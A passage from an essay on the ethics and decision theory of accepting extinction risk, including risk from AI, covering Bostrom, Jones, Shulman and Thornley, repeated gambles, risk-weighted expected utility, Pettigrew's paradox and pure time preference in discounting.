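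These replies weaken the comparison but don't refute it. If the second offer is monstrous mainly because someone has to do the killing, or because the survivors gain so much from the others' deaths, the first offer may not be monstrous. But the critic's objection doesn't depend on a figure as high as 97%, since Bostrom's timing model also treats a 19% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 19% of people.

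Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks it reasonable to ask for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a step. The objection would hold even if the gamble served everyone's interests, just as a surgeon who correctly judges that an operation would help still may not operate on a patient who refuses. An early launch would also expose the young to the same risk as the old and the sick, who have the least to lose by it. Bostrom recognises this conflict of interests and notes that giving extra weight to the worst off would generally favour an earlier date. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

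### How much wealth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk faster economic growth can justify. AI might raise growth from 2% a year to 10%, but it might also kill everyone. To compare the two, he needs to know how much people value staying alive relative to what they can buy.

Economists estimate the value of life from choices about small risks. If workers demand an extra $1,000 to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. That sum is the value of a statistical life, and US government agencies use figures of about this size. For a forty-year-old with 40 years to live, it works out to $250,000 per year of life. Average annual consumption in Jones's figures is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

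The answer also depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure it by relative risk aversion. When this is 1, utility is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility approaches an upper limit.

Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's, and let death have a utility of 0. To make a year of life worth six years' consumption today, Jones's functions become

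u(c) = 6 + ln c, for relative risk aversion of 1

u(c) = 7 − 1/c, for relative risk aversion of 2

Both agents' utilities equal 6 at today's consumption. A permanent tenfold rise in consumption increases the logarithmic agent's utility to 8.3 and the second agent's to 6.9. Dividing by 6 gives k, which is 1.38 for the logarithmic agent and 1.15 for the second, so they would accept extinction risks of up to about 28% and 13%. Since the second agent's utility can never exceed 7, she would not accept a risk above 1 − 6/7, or 14.3%, however much consumption rose.

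| Consumption rises permanently to | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 times today's | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| Twice today's | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Ten times today's | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| Any amount, however large | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

A 1% rise in consumption can justify an extinction risk of about a sixth of 1%, because a year of life is worth six years' consumption. The curvature of utility hardly matters for gains this small, but the risk that a large gain can justify depends almost entirely on it. The evidence about curvature is weaker, because workers' willingness to accept slightly dangerous jobs shows the slope of utility near their present income but very little about the level of utility at ten times that income.

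Poorer people should accept more risk for the same proportional gain. With relative risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average would accept a 16.7% risk to double her consumption, while someone who consumes the average would accept 7.7%.

Jones's own figures are the largest one-time risks of extinction worth taking to raise ongoing growth from 2% to 10%. The cut-off is 35% with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% with relative risk aversion of 2, and 1.9% with relative risk aversion of 3. The last two are lower than in the table partly because people in his model would get much richer even without AI, so they gain less by taking the risk. Even if AI made consumption infinite at once, the cut-offs for risk aversion of 2 and 3 would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%. With logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain extinction would then be worth taking, which Jones finds unappealing.

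In a simpler model, society chooses how many years to run a dangerous AI. Each year adds 10% to consumption and carries a constant risk of extinction. Society should continue until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. The value of a year of life starts at 6, and with a yearly risk of 1% the stopping point is 10. With logarithmic utility, it reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years and involves a one-in-three chance of extinction. With relative risk aversion of 2, it reaches 10 after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the stopping point is 5, which is below the starting value, so society should never run the AI. Under logarithmic utility, changing a made-up risk figure from 1% to 2% therefore changes the recommended running time from 40 years to zero.

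The cut-off is much higher if AI also lengthens life. Suppose AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The cut-off then rises from 4.9% to 29.0% for relative risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for 3. Someone who already has a house gains little happiness from a second one, but extra years of life are worth having however rich she is. With Jones's discount rate of 1%, the longer life is worth a third more than the shorter one, and by the break-even formula that alone justifies a risk of 25%.

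Jones's low estimates of acceptable risk and Bostrom's high ones can both be correct on their own assumptions, largely because the two gambles offer different benefits. Bostrom's offers extra years of life, which may remain as valuable as they accumulate, while Jones's, in its basic form, offers extra goods, which add less value the more people have. For most people with bounded utility, an AI that made everyone rich but cured no diseases would justify only a modest risk of extinction. If they believed it would also cure ageing, self-interest could lead them to accept a much higher risk.

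Jones points out that in all these calculations, a 10% chance of human extinction is no worse than a disaster that kills a random 10% of the population, because an individual has the same chance of dying in either. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and anyone who does should use a lower cut-off for acceptable risk.

### Paying for safety

Self-interest can also support caution, because the same $10 million value of life used in Jones's gamble implies that people should pay a great deal to reduce a risk they already face.

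Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations do not matter. They combine Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war to get at least a 17% chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people in the next hundred years, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since the world will have fewer than nine billion people in the next ten years, such a disaster would kill at least five in nine. An American's chance of dying in one within a decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

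At $10 million a life, removing a tenth of the 1% risk would be worth $10,000 to each American, or more than $3 trillion to the whole country. The estimates behind the 1% are mostly judgements, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimate the most speculative. But even if the risk were only 0.1%, removing a tenth of it would still be worth over $300 billion.

Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their calculation for a political reason. A government that gave overwhelming weight to the existence of future generations would have to impose extreme costs on its citizens for minute reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. A policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would impose lower costs on them, and Shulman and Thornley claim that it would still reduce the risk of an irreversible catastrophe by almost as much.

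In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of national income facing a death rate of about 0.3%. A person whose life is valued at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than annual income per person.

How much a society should spend on reducing extinction risk depends on how effective the spending is. Jones assumes that the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1%, that spending could eliminate at most half of it, and that spending a full year's national income would eliminate a quarter of it. On these assumptions, a selfish population should spend 15.8% of its income each year. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the figure is still 8.3%. In most of the cases he tries, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile, though the best amount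 can be zero when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Nobody knows how effective such spending would be, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a society that spends almost nothing needs a reason to think that the money would be wasted.

Jones's two papers are compatible. A self-interested person may spend heavily to cut a risk from 10% to 5% and then accept the remaining 5% for the sake of a much longer life. But it would be against her interest to run a risk that she could have removed cheaply.

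Wealth may strengthen this motive. As people get richer, they value additional consumption less and additional years of life more. In the worked example with relative risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, but 69 years of consumption at the higher level once people are ten times richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) models growth and extinction risk using this idea. According to Jones, that paper and a later one by Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell (2024) suggest that we may live in a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy ourselves but not enough wealth to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might then be safer in the long run because it would shorten this period, even if it raised the risk for a while.

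The pessimist about small accepted risks drew the opposite conclusion about faster change because he expected it to bring more of these risks per century. Which of them is right depends on whether safety spending can outpace new dangers and whether rich societies will buy the protection they want. The second is doubtful when developers are racing each other.

### Where self-interest stops

Even a society that spent as much on safety as self-interest justifies would still accept small risks of extinction. If a life is valued at $10 million, the three-in-a-million risk attributed to Compton costs each person $30. An American who cares only about her own life should therefore accept that risk for any benefit worth more than $30 to her. If she also minded the end of humanity 98 times as much as her own death, and counted it as a separate loss, the benefit would have to be worth about $3,000,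 and the rules of expected utility allow either threshold.

The acceptable risk also depends on who decides. In Bostrom's simple model, the break-even risk is 97.1% for someone with 40 years left and 99.9% for someone with one year left. In the version where medicine adds only 20 years, the figures are 33% and 95%. An old ruler who cares only about himself would therefore take gambles that a young one would refuse, even if he is just as rational and well informed.

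Self-interest gives people the least reason to fund protection that would help only later generations. Someone who dies in a nuclear war gains nothing if a few thousand survivors rebuild civilisation afterwards. A well-stocked refuge could determine whether they do, but it would save few of the people who pay for it, so it fails a cost-benefit test that counts only their own survival. Shulman and Thornley think governments should build such refuges anyway, spending up to the amount that citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future.

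## Repeated gambles and the rule of maximising expected utility

Whether $30 or $3,000 is a fair price for a three-in-a-million chance of extinction depends on a person's ends. But the rule of maximising expected utility may also be at fault. Under that rule, an agent should keep taking the same risk as long as each gain is large enough. The pessimist about small accepted risks came to suspect the rule and tested it with a card game.

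An honest dealer has an endless deck. Half the cards have a star, a tenth have a skull, and the rest are blank. Each star doubles the player's utility for the rest of her life, a skull kills her, and a blank does nothing. She can stop drawing whenever she likes.

Let death have a utility of 0 and her present life 1. The expected utility of drawing one card is

0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.4

so she should draw. After a star she faces the same choice with everything doubled, so she should draw again. After 50 draws her expected utility is 1.4⁵⁰, or about 20 million times what she started with, and her chance of being alive is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. However many cards she plans to draw, a plan with one more is better, yet if she never stops she will almost surely die. The rule favours every single card but gives her no best plan.

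In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran a cryptocurrency exchange, was willing, with some caveats, to keep playing. Ten rounds would raise the expected number of Earths from 1 to 1.22 but leave a one in 840 chance that any Earth remained.

### What doubling utility means

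As with the 1% gain, many people refuse the card game because they take "utility" to mean money or pleasure. If each star doubled her wealth, a player might well stop after two or three, and expected utility theory would permit this. But by the break-even formula, she would accept a 50% risk of death to double her utility. After ten stars her life would have 1,024 times its original utility, so at the start she would have accepted a 99.9% risk of death to go straight there. If she says that no life could be worth that risk to her, she is denying that the dealer can do what he promises, which is consistent with maximising expected utility.

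This explains much of the discomfort, but some people's ends seem to allow endless doubling. Someone who wants as many people as possible to live good lives may think that 2,000 planets of happy people are twice as good as 1,000, and she can't dismiss the offer as a confusion about words.

Making death worse doesn't help much either. Suppose death has a utility of −10, while her present life still has a utility of 1 and the stars work as before. A single card now has an expected utility of only 0.4, so she would refuse it. But if she could commit to five cards, the expected utility would be about 1.3, and longer commitments would be better still.

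### A ceiling on utility

She does stop drawing if her utility has an upper limit. Suppose nothing could be more than 100 times as good for her as her present life. Six stars take her to 64 times, and a seventh takes her to the limit. Blanks make no difference, so her chance of drawing each new star before a skull is five in six. She should try for all seven and then stop, and her chance of living to enjoy them is 28%.

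With a ceiling of 2, she would stop after one star, having run a one-in-six risk of death. She would refuse to play at all only if the ceiling were below 1.2. Jones's agent with relative risk aversion of 2 has a ceiling that low when the prize is consumption.

The game therefore ends if a person's utility has a ceiling, even though she still maximises expected utility, and an honest dealer could not make her the original offer. But the axioms behind expected utility do not require a ceiling, at least for gambles with a finite number of outcomes, and whether a person has one depends on what she wants.

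### Betting for the long run

A professional gambler might say that the player's mistake is to keep staking everything. The Kelly criterion, a rule for repeated bets that the physicist John Kelly published in 1956, sets each stake so that the gambler's wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. This amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker pays even money. A gambler who wants the highest expected wealth should stake everything on heads every time, but if she does, her chance of having any money left after 20 flips is one in 27,000. Under Kelly's rule, she stakes a fifth of her wealth on heads each time. Her wealth then typically grows by 2% a flip, reaching about 7.5 times its starting value after 100 flips.

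The Kelly criterion suits her if she can reinvest her winnings many times and either wants to be almost certain of doing well in the end or values each doubling of her wealth equally. But if she plans to spend the money on vaccines, and every dollar buys the same number of doses, she may care only about the expected number of doses. In that case, repetition alone gives her no reason to follow the Kelly criterion. The economist Paul Samuelson objected along these lines to treating the criterion as right for everyone.

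A player can stake a fifth of her money on a card, but not a fifth of her life. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a player who applied Kelly's formula to her life would refuse every draw. She would even refuse a one-in-a-trillion risk of death for any prize, which violates the continuity axiom. The formula would be useless for decisions about humanity's survival, because every available policy carries some risk of extinction and so would score minus infinity. The sound advice in Kelly's rule is to stake only part of what you have when that is possible.

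### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Some rules other than maximising expected utility also lead to this kind of trouble. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. You die that night after 50,000 trades, holding a ticket for a number of years with 50,000 zeros that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

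Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must be reckless, timid or intransitive.

A reckless theory ranks a gamble above any sure thing, however small the chance of winning, if the prize is large enough. If every year of life has the same value, a one-in-a-trillion chance of 200 trillion years is better than 100 years for certain, because the gamble's expected number of years is 200.

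On a timid theory, some slight losses of probability outweigh any increase in the prize. Suppose t years of life have a value of t/(t + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Someone with these values takes the devil's first five trades and has a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. She refuses the sixth, and would do so even if it offered a trillion times as many years, because the value of 100,000 years is already within 0.1% of the limit of 1.

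An intransitive theory ranks each ticket above the one before, but not the last above the first. If you prefer the first to the last, the devil can lead you through all 50,000 trades, charge you a dollar to swap back to the first, and start again.

Under expected utility, a theory is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit and timid when it has one, so the limit that stopped the card player is a form of timidity. In *Summary*, a plain account of the paradox, Francis notes that it would be unreasonably timid to sit at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops. A timid theory allows that trip but has stranger consequences. If the value of the world as a whole has a limit, whether we should take a risk today may depend on how much happiness there has been in remote galaxies, because that affects how close the total is to the limit. A lower limit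 is also hard to believe in, because another year of agony does not seem to matter less when many have gone before.

Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every finite good. They also argue that it conflicts with the principle that one gamble is better than another if it turns out better whatever happens. A reckless agent might sacrifice almost everything people now have for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, because humanity's future could be vast. She might also gamble that future away for a tiny chance of an even vaster one.

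One response is to stop relying on the theory in such cases. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that people can sometimes violate formal decision theory without being irrational, since they managed without it for most of history. That is a fair answer to the devil, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to allow a dangerous experiment. The government still needs some way to compare a small chance of losing everything with an ordinary benefit.

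### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Buchak (2020), in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a different rule, risk-weighted expected utility, against critics who hold that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Under her rule an agent has a utility for each outcome, a probability for each outcome, and also an attitude to risk. If the possible utilities, from worst to best, are u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, the value of a gamble is

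REU = u₁ + r(q₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(q₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here q₂ is the probability of getting u₂ or better, q₃ the probability of getting u₃ or better, and so on. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which she is sure to get at least, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of her chance of getting it. The function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(q) = q, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%, so the agent is risk-averse.

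Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the rule with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one reserve she is certain to see 49. At another she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. The second trip has the higher expected utility, at 50. With r(q) = q², its risk-weighted value is 0.25 × 100 = 25, so she should take the sure 49, as many sensible people would.

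A critic may reply that if Sheila prefers the safe trip, later birds must be worth less to her than earlier ones. Maurice Allais's case against the independence axiom is harder to explain this way. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a ticket in a 100-ticket lottery where 89 tickets pay $1 million, ten pay $5 million and one pays nothing. Yet the same people would rather enter a lottery where ten of the 100 tickets pay $5 million than one where eleven pay $1 million. Under expected utility theory, the first preference implies that eleven chances of $1 million are worth more than ten of $5 million, and the second implies the reverse, so no utilities for the sums of money fit both. Buchak's rule can fit both, because it can give a single losing ticket more weight when the gamble would otherwise be certain to pay. As Mogensen notes in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes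 and the long-run future* (2024), some theorists reply that regret over losing a sure million is part of the outcome and should have its own utility.

Buchak's rule gives the card player only limited protection. With r(q) = q², the first card has a value of 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.06, which is still more than 1, the value of her present life, so she draws. With r(q) = q³, the value falls to 0.85 and she refuses. But if the dealer offered cards in packs of 100, even this more cautious player would value a pack at several hundred times her present life, although her chance of surviving it would be one in 38,000. However little weight she gives to small probabilities, a large enough prize will tempt her, so Buchak's rule is also reckless if utility has no ceiling.

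### When caution favours extinction

The rule can even make matters worse. Pettigrew combines it with the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, including the welfare of future people. He measures welfare in years of extremely happy life and imagines four futures. In the best, ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years, which comes to 10¹⁹ units. In the worst, the same number of people suffer for the same length of time, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. The table gives his utility and probability for each future, and the weight each receives if r(q) = q¹·⁵.

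| Future | Utility | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so humanity's survival has a high expected utility. A donation that lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 would be worth about a billion years of happy life. The risk-averse rule raises the weight of the miserable future by half and cuts the weight of the happy one to less than a three-hundredth of its probability. The miserable future then has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, which makes humanity's survival a bad bet. An agent who follows this rule should donate to a charity that works for a painless end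 to humanity rather than one that lowers the risk of extinction.

She need not be unusually cautious. Her attitude to risk is that of a birdwatcher who would give up an even chance of seeing 100 new species to see about 35 for certain, and she would draw the first card in the card game. Her caution has the opposite effect in Pettigrew's model because Buchak's rule gives extra weight to whichever outcome is worst. That outcome is death in the card game, but extinction is only the second worst outcome in Pettigrew's model.

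Pettigrew also argues that even people who are not risk-averse should choose this way. In one example, a climber leads a roped party of eight up a dangerous slope and cannot consult them. If she falls, they all fall. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back, though all agree on the odds and how bad an injury would be. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that anyone who might harm others should adopt a blend of their attitudes to risk that gives extra weight to the cautious. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so a donor should choose on their behalf as a risk-averse person would.

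He does not urge anyone to act on this, and admits that he does not know what overall conclusion to draw. Many readers will take the result as a reason to reject the total view, or Buchak's rule, or the idea that morality is only about producing the best outcomes. Changing the probability of extinction does not affect the result, but changing his other numbers can. An agent with this degree of risk aversion would prefer to protect humanity if the miserable future were only a third as likely as he supposes, or if art, science and other achievements made the happy future about three times as valuable. With r(q) = q¹·⁶, however, even an eightfold increase in the happy future's value would not be enough.

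### Replies to Pettigrew

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that the climber example shows what Pettigrew thinks it does. A simpler explanation is that the climber should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. That would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she knows nothing about the patient's general attitude to risk.

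Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find that the attitudes of future people can't guide a choice that determines who those people will be. Suppose you could have a child now who would grow up cautious, and whose life is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy. Or you could wait and have a different child who would grow up to love risk, and whose life would certainly be satisfactory. If you have the cautious child, that child's attitude to risk implies that you should have waited. If you wait, the risk-loving child's attitude implies that you should not have. Pettigrew can answer that the problem disappears if every possible population would be risk-averse, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this unlikely, and the populations might still differ in how risk-averse they were.

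Mogensen objects that Pettigrew's method fails to respect people's attitudes to risk. He describes two people who both have the preferences in Allais's lottery. Under one policy, the first person gets a sure million and the second gets the ten tickets for $5 million, so each has the option he prefers. Under the other, each gets the option he likes less. Whichever ticket comes up, the two policies pay out the same sums, but to different people. Pettigrew's method uses only total welfare, so it ranks the policies equally, although both people prefer the first. Mogensen concludes that respect requires us to assess each person's prospects separately before combining them. But that is impossible for people who may never exist, because they have no level of welfare in the futures without them.

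Pettigrew replied that we owe others a justification for our attitude to risk, not for the choice as a whole. Mogensen doubts that the two people would accept this as a defence of a policy neither wanted, and I think the doubt is reasonable. But these objections do not apply to Pettigrew's narrower claim about a donor who is herself risk-averse and accepts the total view.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that if she dreads a long miserable future, she can work against it directly, for example by opposing permanent dictatorship. That would make better futures more likely without raising the risk of extinction. A peaceful end by universal consent is hardly feasible, since everyone would have to stop having children. More realistic ways to hasten extinction, such as war or runaway climate change, might leave survivors in the misery she wants to prevent. This seems right as practical advice, but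 it depends on what people can achieve. If a painless end were available and nothing else could reduce the chance of misery, her rule would still favour it.

### What a different rule can repair

A ceiling on utility stops an agent from risking everything for ever-larger prizes, and risk-weighting lowers the largest risk she will take. Neither does much to stop her from taking the small risks that worried the pessimist. With r(q) = q², a very small chance of extinction counts for about twice its probability, so Compton's three in a million would count as about six in a million. The break-even risk for a 1% gain in utility falls from 0.99% to 0.5%. For Bostrom's offer of 1,400 years of life, the break-even risk falls only from 97% to 83%.

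The ceiling also depends on the player remembering what she has won. She stops after seven stars because she knows that life can hardly get better. A generation that inherits the winnings of earlier gambles may regard them as normal and want a little more. If so, it starts again at the bottom of its own scale and can accept a small risk for a small gain, as its parents did.

The madman who wants a nuclear war should press the button under either rule. He is certain what will happen if he presses it and what will happen if he doesn't, so his attitude to risk makes no difference.

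## Discounting the future and caring about what outlives us

How much an agent cares about later events is part of her ends, unlike her rule for handling risk, and it has a large effect on how much danger to humanity she will accept. Economists usually represent this concern for the future with exponential discounting. At a discount rate of r a year, a benefit t years away counts for e⁻ʳᵗ of what it would count for today. At 3% a year, a benefit loses half its weight if it is 23 years away and 95% if it is a century away.

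The exponential form is standard because it keeps plans stable. Suppose a government instead divides every benefit by one plus the number of years it must wait. It can have a vaccine plant worth 100 in ten years, or a better one worth 150 in eleven. The first now counts for 100/11, or about 9, and the second for 150/12, or 12.5, so the government plans for the better plant. Ten years later, the first counts for 100 and the second for 150/2, or 75, so the government switches to the worse plant, although only the date has changed. A contractor who predicted the switch could charge the government for allowing it. With exponential discounting, each extra year of delay reduces a benefit's value by the same proportion, so the passage of time can't reverse the ranking.

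This argument does not show that a consistent agent must care less about the future, because a discount rate of zero is also exponential and keeps plans just as stable. It also applies only to agents who measure delay from whatever moment they are in. Someone who gave each calendar year a fixed weight, with 2100 counting half as much as 2050, for example, would never reverse her plans, whatever the weights were.

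### What goes into a discount rate

Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. People have other reasons to discount, and a single rate often mixes them together. The best-known way to separate two of them is a rule that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

discount rate = δ + ηg

Here δ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η is the curvature of utility, which appeared in Jones's calculations as relative risk aversion. If δ is 0.5%, η is 1 and g is 1.6%, the discount rate is 2.1%. Most of that comes from ηg, which reflects how an extra dollar benefits a richer person less. This is a good reason not to impoverish ourselves to leave our great-grandchildren more money, but it doesn't justify caring less about whether they exist.

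A distant benefit may also never arrive. Parfit (1983), in *Energy policy and the further future*, holds that we should adjust for how likely an event is, not for when it would happen. Likelihood does not always fall with time, since a store of nuclear waste is more likely to have leaked after a thousand years than after one. A dollar invested today can also buy more than a dollar's worth of help later. Parfit accepts this as a reason to discount capital that people can reinvest, but not goods such as health or a clean environment.

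The possibility that humanity won't survive is a special case of uncertainty. If the hazard rate is a constant 0.1% a year, the chance that anyone will be around in a thousand years is 37%, so benefits at that date should count for 37% of their value. A pure time preference of 1% a year would reduce them to one part in 22,000 of their value. The hazard rate may not be constant. If there is a one-in-ten chance that humanity soon becomes permanently safe, discounting for extinction never reduces a benefit's value by more than nine tenths, however distant the benefit is.

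### Settling the galaxy

The essayist Goetz expects small accepted risks to end life. In *Rationalists don't care about the future*, he argues that an agent who discounts exponentially would see hardly any value even in settling the galaxy.

Goetz imagines people spreading out from the centre of the Milky Way at the speed of light and making perfect use of each star as soon as they reach it. He treats the galaxy as a flat disc of 100 billion stars, 100,000 light-years across and densest in the middle. After t years, the settlers hold about 120t² stars, and he assumes each year's value is proportional to that number. He discounts future benefits at the rate of return on investments, which he assumes double every ten years, so the weight of a benefit halves every ten years. The total value is proportional to the integral of t²e⁻ᵃᵗ over all future time, where a is (ln 2)/10, or about 0.0693.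 The integral equals 2/a³, or about 6,006.

The first ten years supply about 200 of this total, or 3.3%, and later years supply the rest. Goetz reverses the two, attributing 5,805 to the first ten years and only 3.3% to all later years. Half of the total comes after about year 39, and 99% comes before about year 121.

The general point still holds after the correction. Settlers who can't travel faster than light can only add stars at a polynomial rate, and exponential discounting eventually outweighs any polynomial growth. By year 121 they would hold fewer than two million of the galaxy's 100 billion stars, so nearly the whole galaxy would contribute less than 1% of the value. An agent who discounts this way would accept the certain extinction of humanity in 200 years in exchange for making everything before then about 0.01% better.

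But she would not be indifferent to extinction in general. If humanity died out after ten years, she would lose 97% of the total, so she has good reason to guard against near-term dangers. Goetz's claim that she need not even consider leaving the Earth also fails in his own model, where settling the galaxy is worth about 50,000 times as much as staying at one star. The claim would hold if settlement couldn't begin for a long time. After a delay of 300 years, the whole project would be worth less than a ten-thousandth as much as the first star.

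Goetz also considers people who live 100 times as fast and discount the future by experienced time. He correctly calculates that the first ten years would then contain all but about two parts in 10²⁷ of the value. He accepts that the distant future would matter if value could keep growing exponentially, through some loophole in physics or an endless growth of useful knowledge. He rejects two other ways it could matter, that experienced time could gradually speed up or that resources could be used ever more effectively, because he thinks both would soon reach physical limits.

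The discount rate is the weakest part of the essay. One reader pointed out that investors may prefer early returns for purely instrumental reasons. A woman who cared only about people living a thousand years from now would still rather have a dollar today than a dollar in ten years, because she could invest it for them. Her trades would look the same as those of someone who didn't care about those people at all, so we can't infer from market returns how much people care about the future. With a rate of 0.5% instead of Goetz's 7%, half of the value would come after year 535.

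### Cleopatra's dessert

Ramsey thought the rate of pure time preference should be zero because every generation's well-being should count equally. In *An attack on the social discount rate*, Parfit (1981) examined the usual justifications for discounting, including probability, opportunity cost, the wealth of later generations and our special relations to those close to us, and concluded that none supports discounting for time itself.

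In a later paper with Tyler Cowen, Derek Parfit asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a death today would have counted in Cleopatra's time for about one 700-millionth as much as a death then. An eighty-year life today would have been worth less than four seconds of a life in ancient Egypt, so the pleasure of a dessert could have outweighed it.

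The usual defence of pure time preference appeals to partiality. Parents may do more for their own children than for strangers, and perhaps each generation may likewise favour itself and its near descendants. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen takes this idea seriously and suggests that moral philosophers may agree on a rate of zero because they have overlooked reasons of partiality. He also discusses Parfit's objection that partiality gives us no reason to discount grave harms. For example, a father may buy a toy for his own child and not for a stranger's, but he may not poison the stranger's child to get it.

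Partiality also fits poorly with exponential discounting. We may care more about our grandchildren than about their grandchildren, but people a hundred generations away and people a hundred and one generations away are equally strangers to us. Weights that fall quickly and then level off can produce the same reversals as in the case of the government's vaccine plants. Each generation would want its successors to treat all later people almost equally, but each successor would favour itself.

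Economists who study discounting disagree widely about how much weight to give future people's welfare. In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked 627 scholars who had published on discounting in leading economics journals what they would recommend to an international body for projects lasting more than a century. Of the 180 who gave a rate of pure time preference, which discounts welfare solely because it comes later, more chose zero than any other figure, but the median was 0.5%, the mean 1.1% and the highest 8%. Respondents agreed more about the overall discount rate. The median was 2%, which more than three quarters found acceptable.

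Differences in pure time preference are very important for decisions about extinction. Suppose an agent's concern for people depends only on when they live. The population is constant, people now alive have 40 years left on average, and the hazard rate is three in a million per century. She can take a gamble that would double the welfare of everyone now alive for the rest of their lives and do nothing for later people, but might end humanity at once. The table shows how great a loss extinction would be by her values and the largest risk she should accept.

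| Pure time preference | Cost of extinction, in years of the world's present welfare | Share of the cost due to people not yet born | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 million | almost 100% | 1.2 in a million |
| 0.5% | 200 | 83% | 14% |
| 1.1% | 91 | 69% | 23% |
| 3% | 33 | 45% | 35% |
| 6.9% (Goetz) | 14 | 27% | 42% |

Raising the discount rate from zero to 0.5%, the median among economists, multiplies the acceptable risk by about 120,000. Raising it further makes comparatively little difference, because at 0.5% the agent already cares very little about the distant future. In Bostrom's model, discounting instead lowers the acceptable risk, because the prize is centuries of extra life and discounting makes it less tempting. If the prize were a proportional gain in welfare that lasted as long as humanity did, discounting would shrink the prize and the loss by the same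 proportion, and the largest acceptable risk would be the same at every rate.

Instrumental rationality does not determine which row of the table an agent should be in. At most, it requires her to avoid reversing her plans, which she can do with any constant discount rate. When another reader told Goetz that rational agents may care about whatever they like, he conceded that he had no firm basis for calling an agent irrational for caring more about the world in a thousand years than about the world tomorrow. His title is therefore misleading, because his argument applies only to agents who already have a positive rate of pure time preference. Ramsey and Parfit could reply that a positive rate is a moral mistake, but they would then be criticising the agent's ends, not her reasoning about means.

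### When fear of extinction makes people impatient

Even an agent without any pure time preference should discount for the chance of extinction, and this may weaken her motive to prevent it. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider a person who, in each period, faces a chance m of dying from individual causes and a chance M of dying because humanity becomes extinct. If she is selfish, the two risks affect her in the same way. She reaches the next period with probability (1 − m)(1 − M), so she discounts at roughly m + M.

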